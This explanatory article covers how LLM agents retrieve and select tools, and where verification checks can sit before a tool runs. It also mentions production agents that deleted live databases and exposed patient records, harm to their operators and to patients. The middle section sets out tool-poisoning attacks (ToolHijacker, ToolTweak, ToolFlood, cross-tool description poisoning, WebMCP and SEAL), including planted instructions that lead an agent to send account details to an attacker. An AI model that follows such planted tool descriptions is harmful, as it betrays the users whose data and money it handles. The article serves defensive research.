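# Security-aware tool selection in LLM agents: checks between tool retrieval and execution

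## From a tool library to a tool call, and where a verification layer sits

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that also lets the model act by giving it tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email, edit a file or move money. The model names a tool and writes out the values the tool needs, and the program runs it. The program can list a handful of tools in the model's prompt, but when there are thousands, a search component first finds the few that seem to fit the task, and the model chooses among those.

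Security-aware tool selection places checks between the search for a tool and the moment it runs. The search ranks tools only by how well they match the task, so a close match can still be a tool that an attacker published, or one that does serious damage if the model misuses it.

### The pipeline

An agent's tool library is the full set of tools it could use, often written by many unrelated publishers. Each tool has a tool description, consisting of a name, a text about what the tool does and a list of parameters. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) point out in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* that the agent cannot see a tool's internal code, so retrieval and selection both rely on this description.

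Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, the paper that introduced an attack called ToolHijacker, set the process out in two steps. Let $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$ be the descriptions of the $n$ tools in the library and $q$ the user's task. The first step belongs to the retriever. It uses two encoders, neural networks that turn a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. One encoder, $f_q$, handles the task and the other, $f_d$, handles the descriptions. A similarity function, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, then gives every tool a relevance score, and the retriever keeps the $k$ highest:

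$$D_k = \text{Top-}k_{\,d_j \in D}\big(\mathrm{Sim}(f_q(q),\, f_d(d_j))\big)$$

$D_k$ is the candidate list. In the second step the selector, a language model $E$, picks one tool $d^*$ from it:

$$E(q, D_k) = d^*$$

In practice the program joins an opening instruction, the task, the $k$ names and descriptions and a closing instruction into a single prompt. Write $h$ for the opening instruction, $c$ for the closing one, $\oplus$ for joining strings and $o$ for the model's output, which names the chosen tool. The prompt $P$ and the selection are then:

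$$P = h \oplus q \oplus d_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus d_k \oplus c, \qquad E(P) = o$$

Under these formulas, a tool outside $D_k$ cannot be selected, however suitable it is. The model receives text written by unknown publishers in the same string as the user's request, and attackers exploit this. Shi and colleagues' template ends with an instruction to choose exactly one tool from the list, so the model still chooses one when none of the options is good.

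The selector then fills in the arguments for the call (the recipient of an email, the amount of a payment), the program runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Alibaba Cloud that repeats this loop until the model judges the request satisfied. One network-management task took about ten rounds of tool selection. In this system, the model picks the tool and writes the arguments in a single step, so there is no point between the two at which to run a check.

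### Why the candidate list is short

Every tool description takes up space in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) put a description at roughly 200 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Real descriptions can be far longer. At Alibaba Cloud, Li and colleagues found that descriptions of 120 network tools took up from 56,000 to more than 166,000 tokens, depending on the model. The six models they compared could hold between 98 and 774 tools, but one of the company's services needs over 921. Loading many tools also slows the model down. With 120 loaded, one model took more than 100 seconds to produce a call.

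Bigger context windows would not solve the problem, because models choose tools less accurately from long lists. As the number of tools grew, the share of cases in which the Alibaba team's model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. *MCP-Flow* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which collected 11,536 tools from public marketplaces, also found that performance fell as candidates were added to the list. Similar names are a common cause of error. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives the example of one tool that notifies a user and another that notifies a channel. In Anthropic's internal tests, searching for tools first instead of loading them all raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less, so the accuracy argument for short lists may weaken as models improve,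 but the cost argument will not.

A list can also be too short. On ToolBench benchmark tasks with 50 candidate tools each, Repantis and colleagues found that the right tool was among the first five in 64.7% of cases and among the first 20 in 77.3%. They also trained a small program to vary the length of the list from task to task. With these lists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% when it always received five tools.

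Current products return only a few tools per search. The feature described in Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool*, which covers its late-2026 models, can search a library of up to 10,000 tools and returns five per search by default. According to the documentation, Claude's tool choices get worse once 30 to 50 tools are available. Unlike in the formulas above, Claude writes the search query itself, and the two built-in search methods match text patterns or shared words instead of comparing vectors, though developers can supply their own vector search.

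### The Model Context Protocol and open registries

Most research on large tool libraries now concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A publisher runs or distributes an MCP server, which offers one or more tools. An agent requests the server's tool descriptions and sends calls in a fixed format. In July, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, gathered listings from 17 marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tools from 124,267 distinct servers. Tools commonly duplicate each other's functions. Eighteen of them send an email through Gmail, some from organisations and some from individuals, and the time since their last update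 ranged from 15 to 480 days. A retriever that compares descriptions has little basis for telling them apart.

Almost anyone can add to this supply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project opened an official catalogue, the MCP Registry, in preview in September 2025. In its launch announcement, the project described the entries as self-reported and said that maintainers remove malicious servers after someone flags them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers there on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. The registry verifies who published a server by checking that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but this is no evidence that the server is safe. The registry leaves code scanning to others, and its *moderation policy* advises users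 to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

### The verification layer

A verification layer is any check that acts after retrieval and before a tool runs. Since the model usually writes its choice and the arguments together, the layer can act at two points, on the candidate list before the selector receives it and on the finished call before the program executes it. The chosen tool and its arguments are available only at the second point.

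At the list stage, the layer can use the task, the tool descriptions, the relevance scores and any registry records about the publisher. It can also consider the other tools in the session. A Model Context Protocol (2026) article on tool annotations notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so risk depends on the whole session rather than on any one server.

Some of this information is limited. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets publishers annotate tools with hints, such as that a tool only reads data or that it can destroy something. When Afsar drew 400 servers at random and tried to start each one, 195 responded, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. The MCP specification also requires agents to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Code is only sometimes available. In August 2026, 49.7% of the registry's servers existed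 only as hosted services, which give clients an interface but not the code behind it, though the publisher may have posted source code elsewhere.

At this stage the agent has not yet set the tool's arguments, and for many tools the risk depends on them. A payment, for example, can be harmless or ruinous depending on the amount and the recipient. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Alibaba team, treat the candidate list as the set of actions open to the agent and reorder it by risk. They state that their method cannot judge dangers that depend on arguments or on the environment, and they leave those to later safeguards.

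At the call stage, the verification layer can see the arguments. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing them to the user and asking for confirmation before sensitive operations. A gateway, which is a server that relays traffic between agents and tools, can also enforce rules at this stage. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, the tool's name is in a header that the gateway can check without reading the message body. The arguments are in the body, unless the tool server's developer has marked a parameter to be copied into a header. A gateway that reads only headers can therefore block all calls to a payment tool, but it often can't block only large payments because it can't see the amount.

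The actions open to the layer follow the same division.

| Action | Effect | Usual stage |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The tool leaves the list, so the selector cannot choose it | List |
| Reorder | The tool moves down, and drops out if it falls below the cut-off | List |
| Rewrite | The selector receives a cleaned or standardised description | List |
| Return nothing | The selector receives no tools, and the agent has to ask the user or decline | List |
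| Hold | The call waits for a person or a further check to approve it | Call |
| Block | The call does not run | Call |

Returning nothing works only if the agent can handle an empty list. An agent whose prompt demands exactly one tool can't, but Anthropic's tool search already treats a search with no matches as an ordinary result, not an error. Developers may not have access to both stages, however. With the built-in search, Anthropic's servers find the tools and load them for the model, so the developer's code can first intervene when the finished call arrives. To filter the results of each search, a developer has to write a custom search.

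Removing and reordering also need spare candidates. If the retriever returns exactly as many tools as the selector receives, a check can remove tools but can't replace them. Li and colleagues' reranking system therefore takes a larger set, typically the 100 most relevant tools, and passes on only the first few. From here on, exposure means that a risky tool is in the list the selector receives, whether or not the selector uses it.

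### Operational risk and hostile tools

A tool can be dangerous for two unrelated reasons. One is operational risk, the harm an accurately described tool can do when an agent uses it wrongly. For example, a database tool's description may correctly state that it deletes records, but an agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy can still destroy a company's data with it. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) cites production agents whose mistakes deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The opportunities for such mistakes are growing. Using download counts, Stein estimates that tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

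A hostile tool is one whose description or code someone wrote or altered to serve an attacker. Suppose an attacker publishes a nineteenth Gmail tool. It sends the user's message, as described, but also forwards a copy to the attacker. Sending an email isn't especially risky, and the agent may use the tool exactly as intended.

A check that catches the deletion tool can easily miss the Gmail tool, and vice versa. Li and colleagues, for example, assign risk levels from a tool's name and description. That suits the deletion tool, whose description is true, but a hostile publisher can write a description that results in a low risk level. Confirming the publisher's identity may expose an impostor, but it does not help with the deletion tool, which does come from the company listed as its publisher. Checking whether a tool behaves as described is likewise useful for the Gmail tool but not for the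 deletion tool.

### An example with six tools

Suppose a bank's customer asks an agent, "What do I owe on my card?" The retriever returns six tools, all published by the bank and accurately described, and the selector receives the first three.

| Rank | Tool | Relevance score | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay_balance | 0.85 | Pays off the card from another account |
| 2 | balance_lookup | 0.82 | Reports the amount owed |
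| 3 | raise_credit_limit | 0.76 | Applies for a higher limit |
| 4 | list_transactions | 0.74 | Lists recent purchases and payments |
| 5 | close_card_account | 0.71 | Closes the card for good |
| 6 | rewards_info | 0.69 | Reports reward points |

Only balance_lookup directly answers the customer's question. The other two tools passed to the selector both change the customer's finances, and one of them ranks first. The retriever is working correctly. It scores tools by closeness in meaning, and a description about paying what is owed on a card is very close to a question about what is owed on a card.

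A capable model would probably still choose balance_lookup, but the agent now depends on that choice being right every time, even though the request didn't need a payment tool. Replacing pay_balance and raise_credit_limit with the next most relevant tools would add list_transactions, which is harmless, and close_card_account, which may be the worst of the six tools to run by mistake.

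## How hostile tools enter the candidate list and get chosen

None of the six tools in the bank example was malicious. An attacker who can add a tool to the library, or alter an existing one, can interfere with retrieval, selection, or how the agent uses its other tools. Researchers have built attacks of each kind, and the attacks differ in which tools they leave for the selector to choose from.

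| Stage attacked | What the attacker changes | Honest tools in the list | Tool that does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and selection | Adds one tool, with a description written for both steps | Usually still there | The hostile tool |
| Selection only | Rewrites the name and description of a tool already in the list | Still there | The hostile tool |
| Retrieval only | Adds many tools aimed at one kind of task | None, if the attack fully succeeds | Whichever tool the selector picks |
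| Use of other tools | Rewrites the description of a tool the agent may never call | Still there | An honest tool |

### Getting into the library

The easiest way to get a hostile tool into the candidate list is to publish a new one. Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, point out that open catalogues such as the MCP Registry set no default limit on how many tools one publisher can add. An attacker can also start with a harmless tool and alter it later. Shi and colleagues note that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the agent has approved it.

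The third route is to take over a publisher people already trust. This has happened on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, through which developers also distribute many MCP servers. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud got into over 500 packages using login details stolen from their maintainers and released tampered versions that appeared to come from the real authors, according to a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alert that Jawad and Brunel cite. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of another npm project, TanStack, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Those versions carried valid proof of origin because they came from the project's own release system. Both incidents involved ordinary software packages rather than agent tools, but attackers could take over an agent tool distributed through npm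 in the same way.

### One planted description

ToolHijacker, an attack by Shi and colleagues, plants a single tool. The attacker knows the target task, such as answering questions about the weather, but can't see the users' wording, the other tools, the retriever, the selector or the length of the candidate list. The attack succeeds when the selector picks the planted tool.

The team tested the attack on two tool libraries, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. For each library, they chose seven target tasks and wrote 100 phrasings of every task, and the retriever returned five tools. GPT-4o picked the planted tool 96.43% of the time on MetaTool and 85.14% of the time on ToolBench. Without the attack, it picked a suitable tool every time on MetaTool. The other selectors were GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four Llama models. The lowest success rate across all eight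 models, both libraries and two versions of the attack was 70%, for Claude 3 Haiku.

A large tool library gave little protection because the planted tool nearly always reached the candidate list. The version of the attack with the highest success rate against GPT-4o got its tool into the top five for every MetaTool query and for 95.14% of ToolBench queries.

The planted description has two parts, one written to match the task so that the retriever returns the tool, and one written to persuade the selector to pick it. Shi and colleagues tested each part alone on one MetaTool task with GPT-4o. With only the retrieval part, the tool was always in the list, but GPT-4o picked it 5% of the time. With only the selection part, the retriever returned the tool for 65% of the phrasings and GPT-4o picked it for 63%. With both parts, GPT-4o picked it 99% of the time. In this test, GPT-4o rarely picked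 the tool based on the retrieval part alone, but almost always did when it saw the selection part. A check that removes the persuasive text could therefore be useful even if the tool stays in the list.

Shi and colleagues also tried five cruder, hand-written attacks, such as a description that orders the model to output the tool's name. These did much worse, and the best reached 32.14% on MetaTool. Most failed at retrieval, because text that has little to do with the task rarely gets retrieved. The team reported that the defences they tried against ToolHijacker, including several detectors, were insufficient.

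### Winning the selection step

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied only how the model chooses a tool, not retrieval. For each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting or checking an email address, they gave the model five tools that did the same job. Without manipulation, each tool should be chosen about 20% of the time. They then used a language model to rewrite one tool's name and description over up to ten rounds, leaving its parameters unchanged, and counted how often the agent called that tool first.

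| Model | Original text | ToolTweak | Fixed sales text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The last column gives results for adding a few stock sentences to the original description, including claims that the tool was the most effective one available and that OpenAI trusted it. These sentences beat the automated attack on five of the six models, so an attacker needs very little skill to shift a model's choice.

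The ToolTweak attack reached about 80% when the attacker could see the competing tools and a sample of user queries, and still reached about 60% when the attacker could see neither. Tool names mattered as well as descriptions. When Sneh and colleagues offered a model two tools that were identical except that one name ended in 1 and the other in 2, the model chose them at very different rates.

A tool described this way can be harmless. An honest company could use the same wording to win business, and Sneh and colleagues compare the practice to search engine optimisation. In that case the user loses little, since all five tools do the job. Persuasive wording therefore gives a verification layer only weak evidence of an attack.

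### Filling the whole list

ToolFlood attacks only the retrieval step. The attacker publishes many tools whose descriptions all closely match one kind of task, so that these tools fill the entire candidate list.

The difference from ToolHijacker is easiest to see in terms of distance, where a smaller distance between two vectors means a closer match. For a task $q$, let $a_i(q)$ be the distance to the $i$-th nearest planted tool and $b_i(q)$ the distance to the $i$-th nearest honest one. A planted tool enters a list of $k$ tools when

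$$a_1(q) < b_k(q),$$

that is, when it matches better than the weakest honest tool that would otherwise have made the list. To fill the whole list, the attacker needs

$$a_k(q) < b_1(q),$$

so that even the $k$-th best planted tool matches better than the best honest one. The second condition is much harder to meet, which is why the attack needs many tools.

Jawad and Brunel tested this on a version of ToolBench with 11,759 honest tools. They defined ten kinds of task, such as checking air quality or sending text messages, and for each kind they used 100 sample queries to build the attack and 50 different ones to test it. An average of 145 planted tools, about 1.2% of the library, filled the entire top five for 91% of the test queries. The selector therefore usually had only planted tools to choose from, so the choice of model made almost no difference. It picked a planted tool for 94.6%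 of queries with GPT-4o, 95.0% with GPT-5-mini and 96.1% with GPT-4o-mini.

With the earlier attacks, a check that removes the hostile tool solves the problem, since the list still contains a legitimate tool that can do the job. After a complete flood, removing the hostile tools leaves an empty list. A more careful selector can't complete the task either. It can at best decline to call any tool, which selectors rarely do. In a test with 100 planted tools, GPT-4o declined for 7.0% of queries, up from 2.0% without the attack.

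Two attacks can have similar success rates despite this difference. Jawad and Brunel also planted ten tools at a time in MetaTool, using either their own ToolFlood or ToolTweak. GPT-4o picked a planted tool at nearly the same rate, 77.2% with ToolFlood and 75.1% with ToolTweak. But ToolFlood removed every legitimate tool from the candidate list for 76.0% of queries, while ToolTweak did so for only 28.2%.

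A verification layer that draws on more candidates may still find honest tools further down the ranking, unless planted tools have filled the larger set too. Longer lists make the attack harder. When Jawad and Brunel planted enough tools to fill five places but the retriever returned ten, the share of queries with no honest tool fell from 82% to 52%. Of the six defences they tried, only a limit on the number of tools per publisher prevented complete takeovers.

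The 91% figure comes from favourable conditions for the attacker. An attacker without access to the real retriever plans the attack using a stand-in, and in this test the stand-in was the same model as the real one. When the two differed, 30 planted tools filled the list for 69% to 87% of queries. The paper's results for small floods are also inconsistent. With 30 tools and matching retrievers, one test gives 84%, while a breakdown by task averages about 41%. The planted tools did nothing when called, so the study measured control over the list and not the damage that might follow.

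### Steering one tool through another's description

The selector reads every description in the list, including those of tools it doesn't use. In cross-tool description poisoning, an attacker alters one tool's description so that the agent misuses another tool, whether or not it calls the altered one. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the ToolHijacker team) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to transfer money between two accounts. An attacker has added a line to the description of an account backup tool, saying that the agent must first email the account details to a certain address for verification. The agent uses a legitimate email tool to send the details to the attacker, without ever running the backup tool.

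The team tested the attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They altered about 40% of the tools in each area, the ones agents used least, and tried to make the agent take harmful actions such as sending money to the attacker. An attack counted as successful if the harmful action appeared among the agent's steps. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, it succeeded on 10.31% of tasks. When the team instead altered the four most important tools and added a lookalike of the target tool, the rate rose to 19.59%.

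These rates are far lower than ToolHijacker's, but this attack has to make the agent take an extra, harmful step that the user never requested, while ToolHijacker only has to change which tool the agent picks for a job it was going to do anyway. GPT-4o-mini, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also more resistant than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shi, Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models may understand and follow the planted instructions better.

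However, 40% is a very large share of tools for an attacker to control, and the agent had all 11 to 27 tools for its area loaded. In a large library, an altered tool would first have to be retrieved for the right task.

In cross-tool poisoning, a hostile tool can do harm without being chosen, because its description can influence how the model uses other tools in the list. A check on the chosen tool's publisher, description and code finds nothing wrong, because the tool that runs is legitimate. The verification layer has to examine the other descriptions in the list or check whether the user's request calls for this action. The team's defence, Tool-Guard, shows the model its tools in separate groups so that a description in one group can't influence the use of tools in another.

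### What a certified bound adds

An attack success rate describes one set of trials, and another set might give a different figure. *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, introduces a method called CATS that reports a certified lower bound on accuracy instead. The method runs many random trials, counts how often the agent picks a suitable tool, and calculates the lowest true accuracy that is still statistically plausible given that count. In the standard Clopper–Pearson calculation, if the agent succeeds in $s$ of $n$ trials, the lower bound $p_L$ is the solution of

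$$\sum_{j=s}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p_L^{\,j}\,(1-p_L)^{n-j} = \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error, for example 0.05 for 95% confidence. An agent that succeeds in all of 100 trials gets a lower bound of $0.05^{1/100}$, or about 0.97.

In the CATS trials, a simulated attacker adds misleading tools, observes which tools the agent picks, and improves the misleading ones for the next round. When the attacker added deceptively appealing tools or crowded the retrieval results, the lower bound fell close to zero. For attacks on retrieval and selection, the bound was below 20% after one round of adaptation.

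The guarantee accounts for chance variation in the trials but not for attackers better than the simulated one, which makes it narrower than the worst-case performance the abstract describes. A low lower bound means only that high accuracy has not been established, possibly because there were too few trials, so it doesn't prove that an agent is weak.

CATS is the same work as the October 2025 preprint by Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh. The two abstracts differ only in the name of the method. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) have since revised the preprint and retitled it *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*. The current version reports an upper bound instead, which is the highest accuracy that is still plausible. This suits the argument better because a low upper bound shows that an agent performs badly under the attack.

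The test used Llama 3.1 8B as the selector, with a pool of 300 tools and a list of ten, and the attacker could add five tools per round. After ten rounds, the upper bound on the success rate was 0.20 both for tools with false signs of authority, such as "official" in the name, and for crowds of near-duplicates. A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose well in all ten rounds, so 0.20 doesn't describe its accuracy on a single pick. The results after one round give a fairer comparison. The upper bound for falsely authoritative tools was then 0.50, down from 0.81 with no added tools. The earlier version reported a much lower figure after one round, below 20%, so the CATS numbers need some caution.

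Yeon and colleagues also ran a test in which the list always contained a suitable tool. The ten-round upper bound rose only to 0.43, so much of the failure came from the model's choice rather than from retrieval. The main tests used four small open models as selectors: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 14B.

### Newer models and longer tasks

The models in all the attack studies above date from 2025 or earlier. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since replaced by newer models, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. WebMCP is a protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visitor's agent. The attacker controls a script on the page, such as an advertising component, and uses it to add a tool falsely described as a required step. An attack succeeded if the agent called the tool and sent it data from the task.

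This worked on GPT-5.4 in 78% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 38%. The agents still completed 81% of the users' tasks on average, so many users would have had no obvious sign of a problem. The ranking of the models is less certain than these figures suggest, because in a separate test in the same paper, a misleading description worked on Claude Opus 4.6 every time. These tests didn't include a retriever, so they don't show whether newer systems keep hostile tools out of the candidate list.

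Task length also affects how often a hostile tool gets chosen. ToolHijacker and ToolTweak measured a single choice, whereas a real agent may make dozens in a row. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a hostile tool over a 20-round task. The tool posed as a translator, and its description included an instruction to call it whenever a certain piece of garbled text appeared. For most of the models tested, the attack's success rate dropped to nearly zero as the task went on, and Qwen 2.5 7B ignored the tool from the start.

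This was apparently because the models had lost track of the instruction, not because they had recognised an attack. When Zhou and colleagues began Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning with a few words about the garbled text, the model went from never calling the hostile tool to calling it about 90% of the time. They then developed a stronger attack that prompts the model to mention the garbled text on its own, and this attack remained effective over many rounds.

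## Re-ranking candidates by relevance and risk

A check for malicious tools would leave the bank's candidate list unchanged, because none of its six tools is malicious. The reranker that Li and colleagues presented at CIKM, an information-retrieval conference, in November 2026 addresses operational risk instead. It estimates how much harm each tool could do, subtracts a fraction of that estimate from the tool's relevance score and re-sorts the tools. The retriever's encoder needs no retraining. On the main benchmark, reranking lowered the share of risky tools in the top five from 17.6% to 14.5%, and an optional rule filter lowered it to 7.3%.

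### Where the risk scores come from

Li and colleagues assigned a risk level to each of the 6,108 tools in two public benchmarks, UltraTool and Seal-Tools. The level depends on how far the tool's effects reach, whether they are reversible and how sensitive the data is.

| Level | Meaning | UltraTool | Seal-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, safe | Only reads, with no side effects or sensitive access | 958 (47.1%) | 2,807 (68.9%) |
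| 2, low | Minor reversible actions, or access to non-sensitive personal data | 799 (39.3%) | 1,197 (29.4%) |
| 3, medium | Access to sensitive data, or lasting changes to stored data | 155 (7.6%) | 51 (1.3%) |
| 4, high | Irreversible actions, security controls or system-level permissions | 115 (5.7%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 5, critical | Large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy | 5 (0.2%) | 1 (0.02%) |

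A tool counts as risky at level 3 or above. The team's main safety measure, the risky-tool violation rate (RVR@k), is the average share of risky tools among the top $k$.

Three LLM annotators (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) each read a tool's name and description and assigned the tool a single numeric level. The team kept the level if all three agreed, and took the median (the majority's choice) if the votes spanned two neighbouring levels. If any two votes were two or more levels apart, the team chose the level itself. On UltraTool, the annotators were unanimous for 45.7% of tools, and the team decided 16.6%. On Seal-Tools, the figures were 84.4% and 10.8%.

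Krippendorff's alpha measures this kind of agreement. It compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is reliable and anything under about 0.67 is too weak to rely on. Agreement was 0.856 on Seal-Tools but only 0.523 on UltraTool. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the descriptions, which are standardised in Seal-Tools but more varied and abstract in UltraTool.

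Three models can agree and still be wrong, so a human researcher rated a random sample of 150 tools without seeing the models' labels. The researcher chose the same risk level for 60.0% of the tools and came within one level for 77.3%. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily, was fairly low at 0.362. Most of the large disagreements involved tools whose descriptions left it unclear whether they handled personal, financial or health data. The researcher rated these tools as riskier than the models did, so the labels probably understate the risk of tools that read private data.

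The audit also provides little evidence about the most dangerous tools. Only 347 of the 6,108 tools are at level 3 or above, so a random sample of 150 would include about nine of them.

These weaknesses affect both the reranker's training and its evaluation, because both use the same labels. If a dangerous tool is labeled 2, the reranker learns to let it through, and RVR@k doesn't count it as risky.

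Risk scores can also come from code. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) counts the known types of software weakness in an MCP server's source code, weights them by severity and sorts the servers into five risk bands. The scores don't account for what a server's tools do, so a carefully written payment server would get a low score even though its payments are as hard to undo as those of a poorly written one. The method also scales each score between the lowest and highest in the sample, so a server's band depends partly on which other servers are in the sample.

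### Two scores from one encoder

The reranker starts from ToolRet-BGE, an encoder that other researchers had already trained for finding tools. Li and colleagues left it frozen, meaning that they did not change its weights, and trained two small neural networks, called heads, on its output. Let $\mathbf{e}_q$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ be the encoder's vectors for the task and the tool. Then

$$f_{\text{rel}}(q,t) = \text{MLP}_{\text{rel}}([\mathbf{e}_q; \mathbf{e}_t]), \qquad f_{\text{risk}}(t) = \text{MLP}_{\text{risk}}(\mathbf{e}_t).$$

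Both heads output a number between 0 and 1. The relevance head receives the task and the tool, while the risk head receives only the tool. Together they have 196,866 trainable parameters, compared with 335 million in the encoder, so training them takes little compute.

The relevance head learns from pairs. For each training task, the team took a tool $t^+$ that suits the task and up to five tools $t^-$ that don't, preferably from the retriever's top 100, where the mistakes are most tempting. The loss is

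$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} = \sum_{(q,t^+,t^-)} \max\big(0,\; m - f_{\text{rel}}(q,t^+) + f_{\text{rel}}(q,t^-)\big),$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.1. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the suitable tool scores at least 0.1 higher than the unsuitable one.

The risk head learns to predict the label. Training first rescales each level $r_i$ to $\bar r_i = (r_i - 1)/4$, so levels 1 to 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The loss is the average squared error over the $n$ tools in a training batch:

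$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\bar r_i - f_{\text{risk}}(t_i)\big)^2$$

Squared error suits ordered levels because it penalizes large mistakes much more than small ones. Predicting level 4 for a level 5 tool gives a squared error of 0.0625, while predicting level 1 gives an error of 1. However, the two benchmarks contain only six level 5 tools, so the head has very few examples of critical risk to learn from. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} + \mu \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}$, with $\mu = 0.5$.

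When a task arrives, the reranker combines the two scores, using a penalty weight $\lambda$ that is never negative:

$$s(q,t) = f_{\text{rel}}(q,t) - \lambda\, f_{\text{risk}}(t)$$

At $\lambda = 0$, risk does not affect the ranking, and higher values rank risky tools lower. Since $\lambda$ is not used in training, an operator can change it at any time. Li and colleagues tried values up to 0.2 and chose 0.1 using a separate set of validation tasks.

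Risk scores lie between 0 and 1, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalties on two tools can differ by at most 0.1. If the relevance head scores a suitable tool above an unsuitable one by the full training margin, the penalty can't reverse their order. It can do so only when the relevance scores are closer. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the margin no longer guarantees the order, and even at 0.1 the guarantee depends on the head achieving the margin on unseen tasks.

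The combined score doesn't use the labels directly. The risk head can score a tool that no annotator has rated, which matters for a fast-growing registry.

### The six tools again

Suppose the risk head assigns a risk score of 0.75, equivalent to level 4, to the three tools that change the customer's finances. It assigns 0.25 to the two that read account data and 0 to rewards_info. The customer asks, "What do I owe on my card?", and the selector receives the three tools shown in bold.

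| Tool | Relevance | Risk | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay_balance | 0.85 | 0.75 | **0.850** | **0.775** | 0.625 |
| balance_lookup | 0.82 | 0.25 | **0.820** | **0.795** | **0.745** |
| raise_credit_limit | 0.76 | 0.75 | **0.760** | 0.685 | 0.535 |
| list_transactions | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.740 | **0.715** | **0.665** |
| close_card_account | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.710 | 0.635 | 0.485 |
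| rewards_info | 0.69 | 0 | 0.690 | 0.690 | **0.690** |

The top three contain two risky tools at $\lambda = 0$, one at 0.1 and none at 0.3. A small penalty also puts balance_lookup, the right tool, in first place. The penalty keeps close_card_account out of the top three, whereas deleting the two risky tools from the original top three would have let it in.

A riskier tool $a$ falls behind a safer tool $b$ once

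$$\lambda > \frac{f_{\text{rel}}(q,a) - f_{\text{rel}}(q,b)}{f_{\text{risk}}(a) - f_{\text{risk}}(b)}.$$

For raise_credit_limit and list_transactions, this value is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, so almost any penalty removes raise_credit_limit. Removing pay_balance requires a penalty above 0.22, because list_transactions must also outrank pay_balance.

The result also depends on correct labels. An annotator could well treat a bank balance as sensitive data and put the two account-reading tools at level 3, and the human auditor was stricter than the models in cases like this. With a risk of 0.5 each, balance_lookup would score 0.67 and list_transactions 0.59 at $\lambda = 0.3$, so the payment tool, still at 0.625, would return to the top three. Treating harmless tools more cautiously can therefore move a more dangerous one up the ranking, because risk affects the ranking only through differences between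 tools.

### Sharing scores between related tools

The formula scores each tool separately. Li and colleagues added a step that lets related tools affect one another's scores, using a network they call the ToolGraph. Two tools have a link if at least one of these conditions holds:

| Link | Condition | Weight before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Both tools appear together in at least two training tasks | Up to 0.4, rising with the number of tasks |
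| Similar meaning | The cosine similarity of their descriptions exceeds 0.65 | 0.3 times the similarity |
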